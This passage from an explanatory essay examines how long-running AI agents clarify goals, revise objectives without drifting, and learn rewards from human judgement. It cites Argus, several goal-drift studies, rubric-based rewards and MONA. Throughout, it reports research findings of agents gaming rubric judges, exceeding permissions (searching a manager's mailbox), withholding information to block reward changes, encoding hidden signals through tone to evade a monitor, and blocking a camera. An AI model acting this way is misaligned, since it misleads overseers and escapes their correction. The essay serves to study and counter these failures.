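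Interruption fatigue makes each further question on a busy day a greater burden on the coordinator, who may also start replying "yes, fine" without reading. Once more than about a quarter of the replies are wrong, a question is barely worth asking even if it places no burden on the coordinator. None of these experiments measures fatigue, because simulated users don't get tired, so the results probably make frequent asking look better than it is.

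Still, a silent guess about the goal seems the worst of these failures on a long task, because it can spoil weeks of work and people may not catch it. The agent should ask about the goal early and before any step it can't reverse. It can look up facts for itself and save smaller questions for one conversation. It can choose the layout of a reminder email itself and say what it chose.

### Showing a rough draft

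None of this helps if the coordinator has no answer yet. If the agent asks whether retention matters more than sign-ups, the coordinator may guess. If 40% of such guesses differ from what the coordinator would decide after seeing the alternatives, asking has no value by the earlier calculation.

The agent could instead sketch two rotas for a single week, one that keeps newcomers with the same team and one that leaves room for as many new people as possible. If the coordinator's choice between them is misleading only one time in ten, showing the drafts is worth 2.6 points, minus the time it takes to make and read them. REVOIR can do a similar calculation because it counts the correction that follows an action as information.

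The drafts should be easy to discard, and nobody should send them to volunteers. They should also differ on the point in question, because the coordinator can react only to the options they show. If both drafts put newcomers on the early shift, a coordinator who objects to that may never say so.

In the puzzle study, people caught more mistakes when they could see the work. They accepted 30% of the wrong choices when they could see the board, and 57% when the AI only added a precise description of the piece. Expressing doubt about roughly half of the wrong choices lowered the 57% to 36%, but the researchers had to know which choices were wrong to do this. When the model's own uncertainty determined where the doubt appeared, people accepted 50% of the wrong choices and only 60% of the right ones. The agent should therefore show the coordinator the rota and not rely on flagging the parts it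 is unsure about.

Like the assistance games it builds on, REVOIR assumes the user already has an intent, so it ignores the possibility that the choice of drafts shapes the coordinator's preference. If the director prefers the other draft, someone still has to choose between the two.

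## Can the objective be revised during the work without drifting?

By week six, the charity will probably know things about its volunteers that it didn't know in week one, and its original objective may no longer fit. If nobody can change the objective, the agent will spend six more weeks on the wrong work. But an agent that can change it freely can replace any goal it is failing to reach with an easier one. People who hire others have long had a similar problem, and economists and lawyers have studied how they cope with it.

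### Contracts with gaps

*Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a reward function to an employment contract. A complete contract would state what the worker receives for every action in every situation, but real contracts never do. Even an agreement to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200 is incomplete, because neither side means it to require delivery after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

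Some gaps exist because nobody thought of the event, and others because writing the term would take more effort than it is worth or because no court could check whether someone had kept to it. People also leave gaps on purpose when they expect to learn more later and plan to renegotiate, which is roughly the charity's position.

These gaps rarely cause disasters, because other institutions fill them. Courts read implied terms into a contract. People know from social norms what others will condemn. In a relational contract, the parties keep their promises mainly because they value the relationship, so a supplier who wants next year's order will replace the rotten peas even if no clause requires it. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of someone paid to carry boxes across a room. If a vase appears in the way, the worker walks around it, even though the contract doesn't mention vases.

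Somebody also needs the authority to decide what the contract doesn't cover. A standard result in this literature is that this authority should go to the party whose decisions not specified in the contract matter most to the joint outcome.

### Where an AI differs from an employee

A robot rewarded only for moving boxes will knock over a vase in its path. A human worker would avoid the vase for reasons that include having to pay for the damage, losing future work and feeling ashamed. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield doubt that penalties imposed from outside would carry over to an AI. They suggest building systems that predict which actions a community would condemn and count that condemnation against taking them. A fixed list of norms wouldn't be enough, because the right action depends on the setting. The vase might be sacred, or the boxes might contain medical equipment that patients urgently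 need.

Renegotiating with an AI also differs from renegotiating with an employee, who has separate interests and may want payment for accepting new terms. An AI should in principle want only what its designers want, but once it pursues a stated reward, any gap between that reward and the intended goal creates a conflict of interest. An AI that expects people to rewrite its reward might withhold information to prevent the change. At the charity, an agent rewarded for sign-ups would have a reason not to mention that the newcomers keep leaving.

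### Discovery or excuse?

Suppose the agent proposes in week six that the charity stop pursuing sign-ups and work on retention. It may have discovered that recruiting more people is pointless while most of them leave, or it may be explaining away its failure to recruit anyone. The final report could look the same in both cases. If the charity accepts every such proposal, it risks goal drift, in which the objective gradually becomes whatever the agent can finish.

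*Argus* (Li, Wen, Fan and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to revise an objective without drifting. Its software, also called Argus, runs language-model agents on long projects and allows the objective to change only if evidence shows that the old one was unreachable or wrong, someone with the authority to do so approves the change, and the reasons are recorded.

How much an approval is worth depends on who gives it. The Argus team use Bayes' rule to describe how review filters proposals. Applied to changes of objective, it gives

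P(justified | approved) = αp / (αp + β(1 − p))

where p is the share of proposals that are justified, α is the chance that the reviewer approves a justified one, and β is the chance that the reviewer approves an excuse. If half the proposals are justified and the reviewer approves 90% of those but only 30% of the excuses, 75% of approved changes are justified. If the agent reviews itself and approves 90% of both kinds, the figure stays at 50%, so the approval adds no information. And if only a fifth of proposals are justified, perhaps because the agent makes them mostly when it is failing, even the better reviewer's approvals are right only 43% of the time.

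### Who may change what in Argus

*Argus* summarises the working contract as (ι, o, c, v). The user's intent ι stays fixed, while the objective o, the constraints c and the verification criteria v can change. Four roles, all played by language models, share the work:

| Role | Part in changing the contract |
|---|---|
| Planner | Divides the project into tasks and can propose a new objective |
| Engineer | Does the work and produces the evidence |
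| Reviewer | Inspects the results and accepts them, asks for more work or declares the task blocked |
| Manager | Protects the user's intent and admits or refuses changes |

The Manager can freely clarify what the user meant, but the software refuses any change to the objective or a precisely worded clause unless a confirmation names exactly the clauses affected. The Engineer can approve its own work on some low-risk tasks, but not where the rules require an independent Reviewer.

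These rules protect the charity less than they seem to, because its fixed intent, ι, is vague enough to fit all four possible goals. An agent could drift from one goal to another without changing ι, so the protection has to come from the evidence and the approval. In Argus, either the human operator or the Manager, which is itself a language model, can give that approval.

The team also report the opposite failure. In one internal project, the Planner specified one way to check a system. The Reviewer found a more direct way but could only judge the work against the existing task, so the weaker plan stood. The team conclude that limits on authority should be hard to change, while technical choices should give way to evidence from any role. If the charity's agent plans in week one to send reminders by text, the choice of text shouldn't become a rule that the coordinator has to overturn.

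### The evidence from 731 software tasks

The Argus team tested the system on 731 code-repair tasks from SWE-Bench Pro. An independent Reviewer examined 466 of them. It accepted 388 at once, declined to mark 43 complete and declared 35 blocked. After more work, 34 of the 43 passed the benchmark's official tests. Argus solved about 78% of all tasks, compared with about 59% for the same model without it, but used 1.41 times as many tokens as the model alone.

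The Reviewer caught bad work and often got it repaired, but it also missed a lot. A success rate of 78% leaves about 160 failures. At most 44 of those can be blocked tasks or revisions that never passed, so nearly 120 solutions failed the official tests after the Reviewer or the Engineer had accepted them without asking for changes. The Reviewer and the Engineer ran on the same model, so they may have missed the same kinds of errors.

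Argus's developers ran this analysis, and it is observational. The system chose which tasks to send to the Reviewer, and they tended to be harder. Nobody ran the same tasks without the review, so the 19-point advantage is a result for the whole system, not for the review alone.

More importantly, the benchmark fixed every task's objective in advance, so the figures don't show whether a reviewer can tell a justified change of goal from an excuse. They show only whether it can spot faulty code. The report presents Argus as a system for work with no trustworthy score, but its formal definition of a suitable task requires an evaluator that can tell real improvement from a persuasive false claim. The charity could check attendance figures, but it has no evaluator that can check whether retention was the right goal.

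*Argus* gives partial evidence from two projects whose objectives changed during the work. In a mathematics project, the Planner proposed replacing "collect observations" with "produce a proof", and the Manager agreed. The new objective was harder, so the change is unlikely to have been an excuse to avoid difficult work. In a project to write a research paper, the system rejected a series of methods for reducing a model's errors, then changed the aim to studying why such methods fail. This could be a legitimate response to the results or a retreat to something the system could finish. The seven recorded decisions to turn back support the first reading, but *Argus* reports no outside expert's judgement. It also lists the handling of disagreement about the contract as something still to test.

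### Experiments on goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, ran an early experiment on whether agents drift without anyone authorising a change. An agent managed a simulated investment fund and had to either maximise profit or minimise emissions. It received emails and news articles containing arguments for the other goal, but no order to switch. The drift score, from 0 to 1, measured how much less of its budget the agent put into shares that suited its assigned goal than it did without this pressure. With a short instruction to maximise profit, the four models had average scores between 0.51 and 0.93 over 20 runs. Telling them that profit was their "one and only goal" reduced drift significantly.

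Agents had more trouble when they had to pursue a temporary goal and then return to the original one, and all except Claude 3.5 Sonnet drifted substantially. They drifted more through inaction than through action, often buying the right new shares but keeping the old ones. An agent at the charity might similarly start welcoming newcomers well but leave the recruitment adverts running. The researchers suspect that agents copy the pattern of their own earlier actions, though most of the correlations supporting this explanation weren't statistically significant.

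*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the pressure test with newer models, which barely drifted over 30 steps. But some of them continued in the wrong direction when they took over from a weaker agent that had already drifted. Of the models tested, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently recovered. A charity that replaces its agent in week seven should therefore give the new one the approved objective, not just the old agent's history.

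Drift can also come from values a model learned in training. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a written rule and planted code comments with arguments against it. In one setting, the rule was to save time by skipping a security check. GPT-5 mini obeyed at first, but by the ninth of twelve tasks it broke the rule in all ten runs. It hardly ever drifted the other way, from security towards speed. A value learned in training had overridden the written rule. Some of the comments were fake notices from legal staff or auditors, so an agent also has to check whether the person demanding a change has the authority to make it.

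An agent can also keep its goal but exceed its permissions. In *Authorization Drift in LLM Agents*, Cao, Zeng and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks with a permitted route and a tempting shortcut, such as searching a manager's mailbox to improve an email. Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 92% of tasks, but only 40% without overstepping. The most capable models overstepped in 43% to 61% of runs. The researchers designed the tasks to tempt agents, so these rates don't describe ordinary use. On 86% of the tasks they analysed, at least one run succeeded without overstepping, so most violations were avoidable.

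Low drift isn't always good, because these scores measure how closely an agent follows its stated goal, and that goal can be harmful. In another test by Menon and colleagues, hospital agents were told to put insured patients ahead of sicker uninsured ones. Most recent models kept doing so even as simulated patients died. The proposed measures of goal drift are also early and not yet standardised, according to a review, *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026).

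### Missing an authorised change

An agent that never drifts may also fail to notice a legitimate change to its goal. Menon and colleagues tested this by rewriting the agent's original instructions after 15 steps to change the goal from profit to emissions. The GPT and Gemini models switched immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old goal, though Claude usually switched when it could reason first. The researchers didn't tell the agent that its instructions had changed, whereas a sensible manager would have.

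In *SWE-Shift*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) saved coding agents' work partway through a task and continued it twice from the same point, once unchanged and once with an authorised change. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 67% of the unchanged continuations and 25% of the changed ones, and all 17 systems did worse after a change. Only three of the twelve kinds of change altered what the agent had to do, for example by adding a requirement or revising the goal. The others affected things like tools and files, so the drop reflects more than difficulty with new goals.

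Success also required keeping whatever was still valid. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol removed a feature that a collaborator had just added, and all 39 original tests still passed. If the charity changes its goal from sign-ups to retention, its rule against messages at night should still apply.

The way a requirement changed can affect an agent's work even when the final version is identical. *SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave agents the same final requirements either directly or through a conversation that could repeat them, split them up, or replace or cancel earlier ones. Of 100 cases in which an agent succeeded with the direct version, 35 failed with at least one of the four conversational versions. Average success was almost the same (78.8% and 78.7%), so some of these failures may be ordinary variation between runs. But at least one agent kept following a rule that the user had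 explicitly replaced. It seems safer to give the agent a single current statement of the objective than to have it work out which parts of a ten-week conversation still apply.

### A revision log for the charity

Suppose the charity starts on 3 March. The director alone can change the objective, the coordinator can clarify its wording, and anyone can propose a change. By 10 April, the log might look like this:

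| Date | Entry | Evidence | Proposed by | Approved by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Objective: more sign-ups. Reconsider if fewer than half of newcomers return within two weeks. | 11 unfilled shifts a week | Director | Director |
| 17 March | A "sign-up" is someone who has worked a shift. | 7 of the first 23 people to fill in the form never came. | Agent | Coordinator |
| 8 April | Proposal: change the objective to better retention. | Sign-ups rose from 5 to 8 a week, but 11 shifts are still unfilled and only 8 of 24 newcomers returned. | Agent | Pending |
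| 9 April | Correction: 10 of 24 returned. | Supervisor's attendance sheets | Supervisor | Coordinator |
| 10 April | Objective: better retention. Stop the recruitment adverts, keep all other rules, and review on 8 May. | Entries of 8 and 9 April | Agent | Director |

Several details make this change look like a discovery. The agent was succeeding at the old objective when it proposed a new one. The director had decided in March, before anyone knew the figures, what evidence would justify a rethink. The supervisor checked the numbers against records the agent doesn't control, and the corrected figure, 42%, was still below half. The evidence is imperfect because Easter, on 5 April, may have kept some people away, which is one reason to review the decision in May.

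If sign-ups had fallen to three a week and the agent had proposed retention because those three people happened to return, the director should have been much more suspicious. The charity should also keep reporting sign-ups after the change, so that switching objectives can't hide a bad result. These safeguards still depend on which facts the agent presents, and an agent that selects its evidence, as in the Monday reports, could lead the director to approve almost anything.

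Arjmandi (2026), in *The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes*, takes the idea of deciding in advance further with a system that plays puzzle games. A language model can only make proposals, which ordinary code accepts or rejects. The code treats a rule about the game as tested only if a prediction logged before the action matches what happened. With the stored plan, the agent never abandoned it; when Arjmandi removed the stored plan, the agent abandoned it at essentially every step. This is weak evidence for storing the plan, because an agent that can't see a plan will naturally depart from it. The result also comes from two usable runs of one game, and no version of the system completed a level.

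Besides the log, which records the reasons for its decisions, the charity needs a separate page that gives the agent only the current objective and rules. Common office software may not help much with this page. *Goals as First-Class Abstractions in Human-AI Collaboration* (Tankelevitch and Rintel, 2026) reviewed commercial tools and found that they help people track goals but not state them or agree on them. Coding agents already use a similar page, a project file of standing instructions, but they have to reread it to catch changes. *EvoCode-Bench* (2026) includes tasks that test whether they do, by changing such a file without repeating the new requirements in the chat.

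### When the three staff disagree

The log has one approver, so it is clear who decides, but the others may not accept the decision. Suppose that on 10 April the coordinator objects because better retention means more phone calls, and the supervisor would rather have fairer shifts. A vote may not help, because if the staff's rankings form a cycle, whoever sets the order of the votes can determine the result.

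The theoretical paper *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) separates three roles that are easy to confuse here. The principal is the person or organisation for whom the agent acts. A delegator assigns it a task, and an owner keeps it running and can shut it down. The charity is the principal, and the director speaks for it. The coordinator gives the agent tasks every day, which makes them a delegator but doesn't give them the right to change the objective. If the coordinator says "forget sign-ups, help me keep the people we've got", the agent should log this as a proposal and tell the director.

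The result from contract theory favors the coordinator instead, because the coordinator's daily decisions probably affect retention more than anything the director does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield also distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, the ability to decide in practice. A director who approves whatever the agent recommends has only formal authority. One compromise would let the director choose the objective but require the coordinator's consent to any plan that adds to their hours, and the supervisor's consent to changes in how shifts run.

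While a dispute is open, the agent can continue under the last approved objective and avoid steps that would be hard to undo. This default favours whoever prefers the old objective and gives them a reason to delay, so the log should include a date by which the director must decide. It should also include the objections, because the coordinator's warning about phone calls may become evidence for the next revision.

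## Can human judgement replace a written reward?

Once the director has approved "better retention" as the objective, someone still has to judge whether a particular rota or welcome message serves it. Staff can often recognise a good message without being able to write a formula for one, and training can use their judgements if they are turned into numbers. Staff can compare finished results, grade work against a list of criteria, or approve each step before anyone knows the outcome. In practice, a language model often does most of the judging, so the training depends heavily on how well the model's judgements match people's.

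### Learning a reward from comparisons

Suppose the coordinator looks at pairs of draft rotas and picks the better one each time. A reward model is a neural network that gives each rota a score, and training adjusts it until the scores predict the coordinator's choices. The usual formula, the Bradley–Terry model, is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A)))

where r is the score. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula gives a 73% chance that the coordinator prefers A. If they pick B, training raises B's score and lowers A's. Reinforcement learning then trains the agent to produce rotas with high scores, and the coordinator doesn't have to look at every one.

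The method can work well. *NeurIPS 2021 Competition proposal* (Shah, Wild and colleagues, 2021) cites a project that got strong results in summarising articles by imitating human summaries and learning from human comparisons between summaries. The proposal itself was for a harder test, the MineRL BASALT competition, which ran in 2021 and 2022. It set four tasks in the video game Minecraft, described only in words:

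- find a cave;
- make a waterfall and take a scenic picture of it;
- build an animal pen next to a village house and lead a pair of animals into it;
- build a house in the style of the village without damaging the village.

The organisers chose an open-ended game because many simpler ones reveal the goal. In many Atari games, an agent that makes the wrong moves dies or gets stuck, so even an agent driven purely by curiosity gets a high score. Minecraft has no such hints about what makes a waterfall scenic. Human judges watched videos of two agents attempting the same task and chose the better one, and a rating system turned thousands of these choices into scores.

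### What won in Minecraft

The winners relied mostly on hand-written code and imitation. The 2021 winner, team KAIROS, used about 82,000 human-labelled images to train a program to recognise things like caves and animals. Its agent learned to navigate by imitating human players, and the team scripted most of the rest, as Shah, Wang and colleagues (2022) describe in *Retrospective on the 2021 MineRL BASALT Competition on Learning from Human Feedback*.

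The third-place team, NotYourRL, trained a reward model that predicted the preferred clip more than 80% of the time on all four tasks. Training on its scores didn't visibly improve the agent, so the team left it out. A rule, not people, had generated the comparisons. It always ranked a human player's clip above an agent's and an agent's above random play, and it ranked later clips above earlier ones. A model could predict most of these rankings by telling skilled players from clumsy ones, without learning anything about the tasks themselves, such as making a waterfall.

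Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Solving Fuzzy Tasks with Human Feedback*, report the 2022 scores, averaged over the four tasks:

| Entry | Main method | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Two human experts | – | 2.43 and 2.17 |
| GoUp (winner) | Scripts, with trained models to recognise targets | 0.73 |
| UniTeam (second) | Copying human actions from similar situations | 0.13 |
| Organisers' baseline | Imitation | −0.32 |
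| KAIROS | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.36 |
| KABasalt | Imitation and human comparisons | −0.38 |
| Random agent | – | −1.35 |

The winner scored closer to the baseline than to the weaker human. The two teams that learned from human comparisons scored slightly below the baseline, although both won prizes for their research. This isn't strong evidence against reward models, because teams had at most four days of computing on one graphics card and ten hours of human feedback to train agents for all four tasks. KABasalt also had to get incompatible software to work together.

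A follow-up, *BEDD* (Milani, Kanervisto and colleagues, December 2023), notes that no agent had matched human performance after two competitions. These agents are now four years old, so their scores are weak evidence of what current agents could do. AssistanceZero's later success at building houses in Minecraft also leaves open whether human judgement can replace a written reward, because its training program had access to the blueprint.

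Human judging also takes a lot of time. The 3,049 comparisons in *BEDD* took 273 hours, or more than five minutes each. At that rate, the charity's three staff would manage about 400 comparisons if each gave an hour a week for twelve weeks. Milani and colleagues suggest adding automatic evaluation for quick feedback during development, while keeping human judges for the final result. Much of the newer work on open-ended text goes further by using language models as judges during training.

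### Turning criteria into a reward

A judge of this kind needs to know what to look for, and a rubric provides a list. In *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), each request has its own rubric of 7 to 20 criteria. A language model checks whether a response meets each one, and the reward is

(total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The weights are 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for avoiding a pitfall. Here is how two drafts of the charity's welcome message to a new volunteer might score:

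| Criterion | Weight | Draft A | Draft B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the time and place of the first shift | 1.0 | Yes | Yes |
| Names the person who will meet the newcomer | 0.7 | Yes | Yes |
| Mentions parking | 0.3 | No | Yes |
| Avoids promising a regular shift | 0.9 | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 2.6/2.9 = 0.90 | 2.0/2.9 = 0.69 |

The usual training algorithm, GRPO, has the model write several responses to the same request and makes those with above-average rewards more likely. If these two drafts were the only responses, training would make draft A more likely. The first two criteria would have no effect, because both drafts meet them.

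Staff who can't choose weights could compare drafts instead. If the coordinator prefers a draft that avoids false promises but omits parking to one that mentions parking but makes a false promise, avoiding false promises must have more weight than mentioning parking. *When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (2026) tests this way of narrowing down the weights. If no set of weights fits all of someone's choices, a weighted sum can't represent their judgement. Weights that fit still need a separate check against what the person wants.

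Gunjal and colleagues used rubrics to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. They evaluated it on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians. Their best method scored up to 31% higher, in relative terms, than training on a bare rating from 1 to 10. In that method, the judge read the rubric but gave a single overall mark instead of adding up weights. In a further comparison on 1,000 of the conversations, these were the scores:

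| Source of the reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating from 1 to 10 | 23.9% |
| Rating against a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubrics written by a model without reference answers | 32.0% |
| Rubrics written by physicians | 34.8% |
| Rubrics written by a model with reference answers | 35.9% |

A list of criteria and a reference answer each helped. A model can therefore write rubrics in place of people, but it does this best when given good answers, and nobody has one for the charity's request. GPT-4o-mini judged both the training and the HealthBench results, so some of the gain may come from learning to write answers that GPT-4o-mini scores highly. A gain of up to 7% on multiple-choice science questions isn't open to this problem.

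### Scoring well without getting better

A rubric score is still a proxy for response quality, and the difference between them shows up in long training. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade the same test responses every 20 steps. Both scores rose at first. After about 240 steps, the stronger judge's score peaked at 31% and began to fall, while the training judge's score climbed to 72%.

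One cause is that the judge gives responses credit for criteria they don't meet. In *MetaRubric* (2026), Fan and Yoon describe a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a heart procedure. The rubric requires the response to ask where the patient lives. The response only mentions that guidelines vary by region, but the judge still gives credit. To measure how common this is, Fan and Yoon had another model delete the required content from 1,000 responses that had earned credit for a criterion. GPT-4o-mini still gave credit in 82.0% of the cases it had originally credited, and GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. One such error could reverse the result for the welcome messages. If the judge overlooked Draft B's promise of a regular shift, B would score 1.0 and beat A.

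A stronger judge reduces this problem. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) took the criteria that a training judge newly marked as satisfied and measured how many of those judgements a panel of three leading models unanimously rejected. On medical questions, the share rose from 39% to 65% during training with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, but stayed between 15% and 21% with GPT-OSS-120B. About a third of the wrong credits went to responses that met only part of a criterion with several requirements, so splitting such criteria might help.

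But a stronger judge doesn't correct flaws in the rubric itself. Mahmoud and colleagues had the panel compare the medical model they had trained with the stronger judge against the original model. The panel's models preferred the trained version on 85.8% of requests when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored 1.07 points higher than the original for completeness, but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

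This is unsurprising because 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a response for containing something, and only 8.6% rewarded it for being correct or leaving something out. It is easier to list what a good answer includes than all the ways an answer can be bloated or misleading. The panel consists of models too, so the experiment doesn't show that people would prefer the original, only that the same judges can reach opposite verdicts depending on whether they have the rubric.

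*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Hao and colleagues, 2026) plants a known bias in the judge to see how training exploits it. In one case, the reward included a bonus for self-praise, and the trained model scored 36.1 on HealthBench, compared with 47.4 after training without the bonus and 42.8 before training. Models learned to exploit the bias in six of eight settings, after 68 to 478 steps. They tended to do so sooner when the rewarded habit was already associated with good answers. If the charity's best messages are also cheerful, an agent will probably soon learn to exploit a judge that overvalues cheerfulness.

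Yang and colleagues reduce the gaming by ignoring a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no trick works every time. On science questions, leaving out about half the criteria raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 50.4% to 57.4%. Without this change, the score had peaked at 67.5% earlier in training. Stopping at that peak would have worked better, but identifying it requires paying for a stronger judge.

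### Rewriting the rubric during training

Another response is to change the criteria as the model improves. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2025) compares pairs of responses and derives new criteria from their differences. In *EvoRubrics* (2026), the model that writes the rubric and the model that answers improve together within each training step.

Revising a rubric can also discard useful criteria. To avoid this, *RARE* (Tian, Xu and colleagues, 2026) replaces a criterion only when every current response earns full marks on it, because that criterion then has no effect on training. A small model trained to write video scripts scored 71.98 out of 100 with a fixed rubric for each request and 75.80 with *RARE*. Two other ways of revising rubrics, adapted from earlier work, did slightly worse than the fixed rubrics they started from.

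The gain was largest when the new criteria targeted flaws in the current scripts (3.82 points) and about half as large when they described desirable qualities (1.98). This fits Mahmoud and colleagues' finding that rubrics include too little about what to avoid. GPT-5.4 both wrote the revisions and scored the final scripts, which could have favoured the method, but people who compared scripts without knowing their origin also preferred it.

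A criterion may still matter when every draft meets it. If every draft welcome message gives the time and place, this method can drop that criterion, and a later draft could leave out those details without losing reward. Tian and colleagues found that the model still largely met earlier requirements, but the charity would want to keep checking the essential ones.

Fan and Yoon use a stricter rule. Revisions may clarify a criterion but not change what it requires, and they take effect only if they improve agreement with reference judgements that weren't used to write them. For example, "considers the patient's location" can become "asks for the patient's location". The charity made the same distinction in its revision log, where the coordinator could define a "sign-up" but only the director could change the objective.

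### When the graders disagree

Clearer grading instructions increase agreement among models more than agreement between models and people. Han and Kim (2026), in *Agreement Without Alignment*, had five models grade the same texts, then rewrote the clauses in the instructions that divided the models most. On news summaries, agreement among the models rose by 0.069 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change. On medical conversations and everyday chat, neither kind of agreement clearly improved.

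How well models' judgements match people's depends on the criterion. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) compared five models with three people on the same material. On task quality, models agreed with people 88% as much as people agreed with each other. On two more subjective rubrics, the figures were 58% and 66%. A criterion like "names the person who will meet the newcomer" is probably safe to leave to a model, but one like "shares the heavy work fairly" is not.

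Replacing one judge with another can also change the standard. In *Autorubric* (2026), Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 disagreed on 600 of 2,793 judgements, and in 75% of those cases Gemini gave credit where Claude did not.

Physicians also disagree. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) attributes 81.8% of the variation in their disagreement to the individual case, and little to the criterion or the physician. The odds of disagreement more than doubled when a case lacked information that someone could have supplied, but had no detectable association with genuine medical ambiguity. The charity might do better to tell its judges who did the lifting last week than to start by rewording "fair".

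### Approving one step at a time

The judges discussed so far assess finished work. Process supervision rewards the individual steps that lead to it, which makes it easier to tell which ones helped. For example, *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026) ties each rubric criterion to a step in a model's reasoning.

But if the agent still maximises its total reward over all the steps, it can take an early step whose main purpose is to make later ones score well. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a way to remove that incentive in *MONA*, which stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". At step i, in state sᵢ, the agent chooses action aᵢ to maximise one of these:

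| Ordinary reinforcement learning | MONA |
|---|---|
| r(sᵢ, aᵢ) + E[γ r(sᵢ₊₁, aᵢ₊₁) + γ² r(sᵢ₊₂, aᵢ₊₂) + …] | rᴵ(sᵢ, aᵢ) + rᴬ(sᵢ, aᵢ) |

On the left, the agent adds up its expected rewards to the end of the episode, discounted by γ. On the right, it gets the immediate reward rᴵ plus an approval reward rᴬ, an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The agent itself has no incentive to plan ahead, so only the overseer considers long-term effects. MONA thus keeps the safety of very short episodes without ignoring later consequences.

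Suppose the charity's agent writes a questionnaire for volunteers and then changes the rota, and the volunteers use the questionnaire to rate the change. The coordinator would give a probing questionnaire 6 points and an easy one 5. The rota change would earn 6 points on the probing questionnaire and 9 on the easy one.

| Questionnaire | Reward now | Reward for the next step | Ordinary total | MONA |
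|---|---|---|---|---|
| Searching | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 |
| Easy | 5 | 9 | 14 | 5 |

Ordinary training favours the easy questionnaire, but MONA favours the probing one as long as the coordinator finds the easy version slightly less useful. The coordinator doesn't have to notice that the easy version is a trick.

### Three tests of MONA

Farquhar and colleagues compared the two objectives in three settings and used exactly the same step rewards for both.

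In the first, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. The reward for the tests depended on whether they were correct, but not on whether they covered the whole problem. With ordinary training, the model learned to write trivial tests and code that passed only those. It earned a high reward but did badly on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

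In the second setting, the model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decide on the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer, while the applicant's cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the model learned to signal the nationality through its tone. It described a Welsh teacher's finances favourably and an English teacher's identical finances with concern. With MONA, it made the best decisions possible without knowing the nationality.

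A monitor penalised mentions of nationality, but the penalty doesn't seem to have caused the hiding, because the model still used tone in one experiment where the researchers accidentally rewarded such mentions.

The third was a simple grid on which an agent had to push one box into a hole, and a camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. An agent that planned far enough ahead blocked the camera with a box and then pushed both boxes in for double the reward, but the MONA agent did not.

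These results support the mechanism but little else. The researchers built the settings around multi-step tricks, the kind MONA is meant to stop. The language model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is now old. Other models or a formula, rather than people, approved the steps.

### The price of the overseer's foresight

MONA doesn't stop tricks that take a single step, such as hard-coding the expected answers. The agent also still has a reason to make its current action look good to the overseer. At the charity, MONA would remove the incentive to change what staff want over several weeks, as the Monday reports did, but not the incentive to flatter the coordinator today. The size of a step therefore matters, because a person can judge "send this message to these ten people" well but not "run a recruitment drive".

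The main drawback is that the agent learns only strategies whose value the overseer can see in advance. In 2016, the Go program AlphaGo played a move that experts first took for a blunder and later considered brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA would make such a move difficult or impossible to learn. The charity's agent might discover that newcomers stay longer if they skip a week after their first shift, but the coordinator won't approve this if it sounds wrong to them. The coordinator will also mistakenly approve the hurried induction if they don't expect it to drive people away.

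Correcting the approval afterwards by looking at what happened brings back the original problem. In the loan setting, Farquhar and colleagues based approval on the later decisions of a frozen copy of the model, and the model being trained soon learned to pass the applicant's nationality to the frozen copy through its tone. An overseer can get help from better forecasters, for example through a prediction market, but then has to make sure they aren't counting a hidden trick as a success.

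Farquhar and colleagues allow for a compromise in which the agent plans a few steps ahead and approval covers the rest. On the grid, longer planning tended to improve performance when the overseer had poor foresight, but it also made the agent more likely to block the camera. In January 2025 they advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, except where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable. They expected the balance to change as agents became more capable.

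### Choosing a kind of judgement

| | Comparing results | Grading by rubric | Approving steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the judge must see | Which finished result is better | Whether each criterion holds | Where a step is likely to lead |
| Human time | Minutes for each comparison, until a reward model takes over | Mostly writing and checking criteria, if a model grades | A judgement on each step, unless a model stands in |
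| If the judge is wrong | The reward model learns the error and the agent pursues it | The agent earns credit for work it hasn't done, or neglects what isn't listed | Bad steps pass and good ones fail, but setting up later errors earns nothing |

Occasional slips do limited damage in all three, because training averages over many judgements, but systematic errors remain.

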